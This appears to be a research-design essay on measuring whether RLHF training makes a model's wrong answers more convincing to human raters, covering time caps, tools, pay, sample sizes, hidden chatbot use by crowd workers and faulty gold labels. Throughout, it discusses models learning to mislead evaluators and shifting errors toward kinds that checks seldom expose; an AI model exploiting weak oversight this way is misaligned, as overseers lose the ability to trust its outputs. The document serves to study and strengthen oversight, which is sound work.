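1. Run one model before and after RLHF on the same questions, and settle the gold labels before any rater starts. Keep the questions that both versions got wrong and an equal number that both got right.
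2. Screen and train the raters, then assign each one at random to a cap of 3 or 15 minutes, to a tool or no tool, and to flat pay or pay for accuracy. This makes eight groups.
3. Show each rater outputs from both versions in random order, without revealing which version wrote them.
4. Log how long raters spend on each output, what they search for or run, and which sources they open.
5. Compare how often each group accepts correct and wrong outputs, separately for each version.

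Each rater should stay in one group, because someone who has worked with a tool may keep habits formed with it when working without it. Jain and colleagues also let each person take part in only one of their ten conditions.

Wen and colleagues took their time caps from earlier studies. A pilot would be a better guide, because the short cap should cut most raters off and the long cap should not. Fifteen minutes is almost enough for a typical adult to read a full QuALITY passage. The tool should help raters find evidence, for example by searching the passage for a quotation. If it also gave a verdict, the results would be harder to interpret, because raters might adopt the verdict without checking anything.

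Pay could also distort the comparison. A flat $2.25 per output comes to $45 an hour for raters who spend three minutes on each, but only $9 an hour for those who spend fifteen. Raters with the longer time limit would therefore have more reason to rush, which would hide the benefit of the extra time. Researchers could instead pay everyone for the full time allowed. They should also set flat pay equal to the average earnings in the accuracy groups, or they would be testing higher pay as well as a different incentive.

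### Why the conditions must be crossed

Testing each change alone could suggest that none of them works, even if they work well together. A tool does little for raters who have no time to use it. A bonus for accuracy can't increase checking time if raters already work until the time limit, as Wen and colleagues' readers did. A longer limit may achieve little if raters have no reason to keep working.

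The invented figures below show how this could happen. Each is the rise in the false positive rate after RLHF, in percentage points.

| | No tool, flat pay | Tool, flat pay | No tool, accuracy pay | Tool, accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-minute cap | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 15-minute cap | 22 | 20 | 19 | 12 |

From the worst conditions, adding only the tool or only the bonus doesn't change the rise, and adding only time lowers it by 2 points. Adding all three together cuts the rise in half.

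### What to measure

The quantity of interest is how much better conditions reduce the rise in missed errors:

reduction = (rate after RLHF − rate before, poor conditions) − (rate after RLHF − rate before, good conditions)

where each rate is a false positive rate. Suppose raters in poor conditions accept 41% of wrong outputs before RLHF and 65% after, while raters in good conditions accept 30% and 42%. The reduction is 24 − 12, or 12 points.

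The two rates differ by 23 points after RLHF, but they already differed by 11 points before it, because better-equipped raters also catch more of the original model's ordinary mistakes, so only the other 12 points concern what RLHF added.

Researchers can use the logs to check whether the conditions differed in practice. If raters with a 15-minute cap typically stop after four minutes, the experiment has tested the effect of four minutes of checking. For programming tasks, Wen and colleagues recorded how many tests the raters wrote and how much those tests differed. These measures could show whether raters used extra time to write new tests or repeat old ones.

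Researchers should compare raters by assigned group, not by whether they used the tool, because people who choose to use a tool may be more careful anyway. If access to a tool lowers the false positive rate by 6 percentage points on average and 40% of raters use it, the effect on those users is 6/0.4, or 15 points, provided that access alone has no effect on the others. A developer who buys the tool will get the 6-point reduction unless more raters can be persuaded to use it.

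### How many judgments it would take

The cheapest useful start is to compare the two extreme groups, which have either none of the improvements or all three. With two groups and two versions of the model, there are four false positive rates to estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments of wrong outputs needed for each rate is

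n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sum of p(1 − p) over the four rates / (reduction)²

With rates of 65%, 41%, 42% and 30%, the sum is 0.923, so n is 7.85 × 0.923 / 0.12², or about 500.

This assumes that every judgment is independent, but verdicts from the same rater tend to be alike because some people are more lenient than others. The usual correction is

multiplier = 1 + (judgments per rater − 1) × correlation between one rater's judgments

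With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The experiment then needs about 980 judgments for each rate, or about 3,900 in total from 196 raters. Half of the judgments take up to 3 minutes and half take up to 15, so the total is at most roughly 590 hours.

The multiplier is probably too cautious. Each rater judges both versions of the model, so a rater's general leniency raises both rates and mostly cancels out of the difference. Raters also vary in how much more the trained model fools them, and that variation doesn't cancel, but a pilot could measure it.

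Judging an equal number of correct outputs would double the time to almost 1,200 hours, about eight times the 150 hours in Wen and colleagues' human study. At $15 an hour, that would cost about $18,000.

The number of questions also matters. Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions that both versions got wrong. Spreading 980 judgments over 100 outputs would give each output almost ten, and a few unusually persuasive outputs could strongly influence the result. More questions would make the finding more general, but each would need a reliable gold label.

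Finding out which improvement caused the reduction takes more rater time. To test whether a tool helps more under a long time cap than a short one, researchers have to compare eight rates instead of four. Detecting a 12-point difference of this kind takes about four times as many judgments in total, or roughly 2,350 hours for wrong outputs alone. Researchers could reasonably compare the two extreme groups first and run the other six only if the rise shrinks. Even if that first comparison found no effect, one of the three changes could still have helped while another did harm.

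### Training a model against each group

In the second stage, researchers would train one copy of the original model on verdicts from hurried raters and another on verdicts from equipped raters. Researchers would then have new raters judge both copies under each set of conditions, and compare the new raters' verdicts with gold labels.

The table shows two possible results, with invented figures. Each figure is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept on questions that both copies got wrong.

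| | Hurried raters | Equipped raters |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained against hurried raters | 65% | 42% |
| Copy trained against equipped raters, if deception shrinks | 45% | 30% |
| Copy trained against equipped raters, if deception moves | 62% | 58% |

If deception shrinks, both groups of raters catch more of the second copy's errors. Equipped raters accept 30% of them, the same share they accepted from the original model, so training against these raters has not made errors more convincing to them.

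If deception moves to different kinds of errors, equipped raters accept 58% of the errors from the copy trained against them, but only 42% of those from the other copy. Their advantage over hurried raters is also smaller on the copy trained against them, at 4 points instead of 23, which suggests that this copy makes errors their equipment seldom exposes.

The crossed judgments are needed to see that the errors have moved. If each group judged only the copy trained against it, the false positive rate would be 65% for hurried raters and 58% for equipped ones, which would look like a small improvement.

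Equipped raters could also accept a larger share of a copy's errors for another reason, such as the copy being more capable and its remaining mistakes being closer to the truth. To check, the people who set the gold labels should also sort the errors by whether the tool could expose them, without knowing which copy made them. Researchers should also report the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, since a copy that makes far fewer errors may be safer even if each one is harder to catch.

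Gold labels must also come from a stronger check than the one the tool-equipped raters used. Otherwise the experiment could miss errors that fool those raters, which was a risk in Zhang's study of faulty tests.

This stage would take a lot of rater time and computing. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 verdicts. Collecting that many would take up to about 430 hours with a 3-minute cap and 2,130 hours with a 15-minute cap. Each group would also need more than one trained copy, because training runs vary by chance, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they reran the reading experiment. If each copy took three days on eight graphics processors, training three per group would take 144 processor-days in total.

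AI raters could replace most of the human raters during training, with the tool available in only one of the two groups. Researchers would first have to check that the AI raters miss the same kinds of errors as people do under the same conditions.

### Practice and dropout

A rater with a cap of 15 minutes per output could spend five hours judging 20 wrong outputs, while a rater with a 3-minute cap could spend at most one hour. Adding 20 correct outputs doubles both figures. Raters with the longer cap therefore get more practice and have more reason to quit.

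Practice can affect accuracy as much as the conditions under study. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided raters became so much more accurate between waves that assistance stopped helping. The groups should therefore work at the same time and judge the same number of outputs. Jain and colleagues launched the studies in each wave together and analysed only the first 28 or 42 ratings from each person, so that fast workers wouldn't dominate the results. If practice rather than time causes the difference between caps, the gap will be small for raters' first few outputs and widen later.

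Dropout can make a long time limit look useful when it has no effect. Suppose half of all raters are careful and miss 30% of errors, the other half are careless and miss 60%, and the time limit doesn't change either rate. Without dropout, every group should miss 45% of errors on average. If half of the careless raters quit the group with the long limit, the remaining raters in that group miss only 40%.

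Dropout may have made the groups less comparable if completion rates differ between them, or if the remaining raters' practice scores from before assignment differ. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling everyone how long the longest session could be before they sign up. They should also remove careless raters before assigning groups, because removing them afterwards could affect each group differently.

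### Raters who quietly use chatbots

A rater in a group without tools may open a chatbot in another window. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the 46 summaries came from a language model, using a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. They also logged keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier classified all five as human-written.

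In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then tested ways to stop workers from using language models. They assigned 720 workers on Prolific, another online platform, to nine combinations of instructions and obstacles. An estimated 27.6% of workers with no such instructions or obstacles used a language model. The estimate was about 16% among workers who were explicitly asked not to use one and who either could not copy and paste or saw the abstract as an image.

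Asking raters afterwards won't identify most of those who still use ChatGPT. Of 31 workers caught by strong signs, such as pasted text that included parts of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best clues. The direct request had a drawback too, since workers who apparently obeyed it kept fewer of the abstracts' important keywords.

These figures are from 2023 and concern writing, so they don't show how many raters use chatbots today. But even moderate use would weaken the experiment. If a quarter of the raters without the tool used a chatbot that helped them as much as the tool would, a true effect of 12 points would appear as 9, and detecting it would take 1.8 times as many judgments. Paying raters for accuracy could also encourage them to use chatbots, and the resulting improvement could be mistaken for an effect of effort.

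Written reasons can help reveal hidden chatbot use. In the Prolific study, summaries classified as machine-written were much more alike than human ones. Other signs are very fast answers and suspiciously good performance in groups without tools. Researchers could also add a group that openly uses a chatbot, to learn how hidden use would affect the results.

### Suspicion mistaken for skill

Giving raters a tool and a bonus may lead them to expect many errors, and they may then reject more outputs, both correct and wrong. This alone can shrink the rise in accepted wrong outputs after RLHF. Under the standard signal detection model, if suspicion lowered raters' acceptance of the original model's wrong outputs from 41% to 10%, it would lower their acceptance of the trained model's wrong outputs from 65% to 25%. The rise would fall from 24 points to 15, even though raters had not become better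 at telling right from wrong.

Researchers could detect this from the correct outputs. If these raters used to accept 80% of correct outputs, they would now accept only 42%. Researchers should therefore report acceptance rates and d-prime, which measures how well raters distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, for every group. They should also tell all groups the same thing about how many outputs are wrong.

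### Gold labels made in a hurry

Faulty gold labels can spoil the whole experiment, and expert authorship doesn't guarantee good ones. Specialists wrote the 2,500 difficult academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test for AI models, and people with graduate degrees reviewed them (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). But reviewers didn't have to verify a solution in full if it would take more than five minutes. The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review, little more time than Wen and colleagues' readers had.

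The way questions were selected probably increased the share with faulty answer keys. Writers could generally submit a question only if leading models failed it. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is faulty, so questions with faulty keys were more likely to pass this filter.

Later audits found many problems but disagree about how many, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, checked the biology and chemistry questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it concluded that published research showed about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises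 to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. They also argue that some answers come from the question writers' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, approving 668 without changes, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The three-quarters that they revised or left uncertain may include many questions whose original answers were correct, because the researchers approved questions conservatively and also corrected ambiguous wording and missing information. On questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong, eight models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points after the revisions. Some of that rise may be circular, because the reviewers used AI models' solutions as evidence when deciding what to correct.

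If the answer key is wrong, a rater's correct verdict can be recorded as an error. If 10% of the outputs labeled "wrong" were actually correct, raters who never made a mistake would still appear to have a 10% false positive rate. If raters accepted these correct outputs equally often in every group, the measured reduction in the false positive rate would also shrink from 12 points to 10.8, and detecting it would take about 23% more judgments.

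If several equipped raters independently reject a gold label for the same reason, the label may well be wrong. Experts who don't know which group the raters were in should review it, along with a random sample of labels that nobody disputed, because correcting only the disputed ones would favour the raters who disputed them. If the best-equipped raters have 15 minutes and a search tool, the people who set the gold labels need more time and better access to evidence.

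### What a study should disclose

Wen and colleagues note that companies evaluate, train and advertise models using ratings that often come from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on each. Readers can't judge how much such ratings mean unless they know the conditions behind them. A study that relies on human ratings should therefore report:

- the time cap, the typical time raters took and how often they reached the cap
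- which tools and sources raters could use, and how often they used them
- how much raters earned, whether accuracy affected their pay and whose verdict counted as accurate
- who the raters were, how much practice they had, and how many the researchers removed or lost from each group
- what share of outputs was wrong, and what raters knew about that share
- how often raters accepted correct and wrong outputs, separately for each model and on which questions
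- who set the gold labels, how long they had, what they could consult and how often they disagreed
- how the researchers tried to prevent and detect chatbot use
- what information the model and the reward model received during training, including any text that the software cut off
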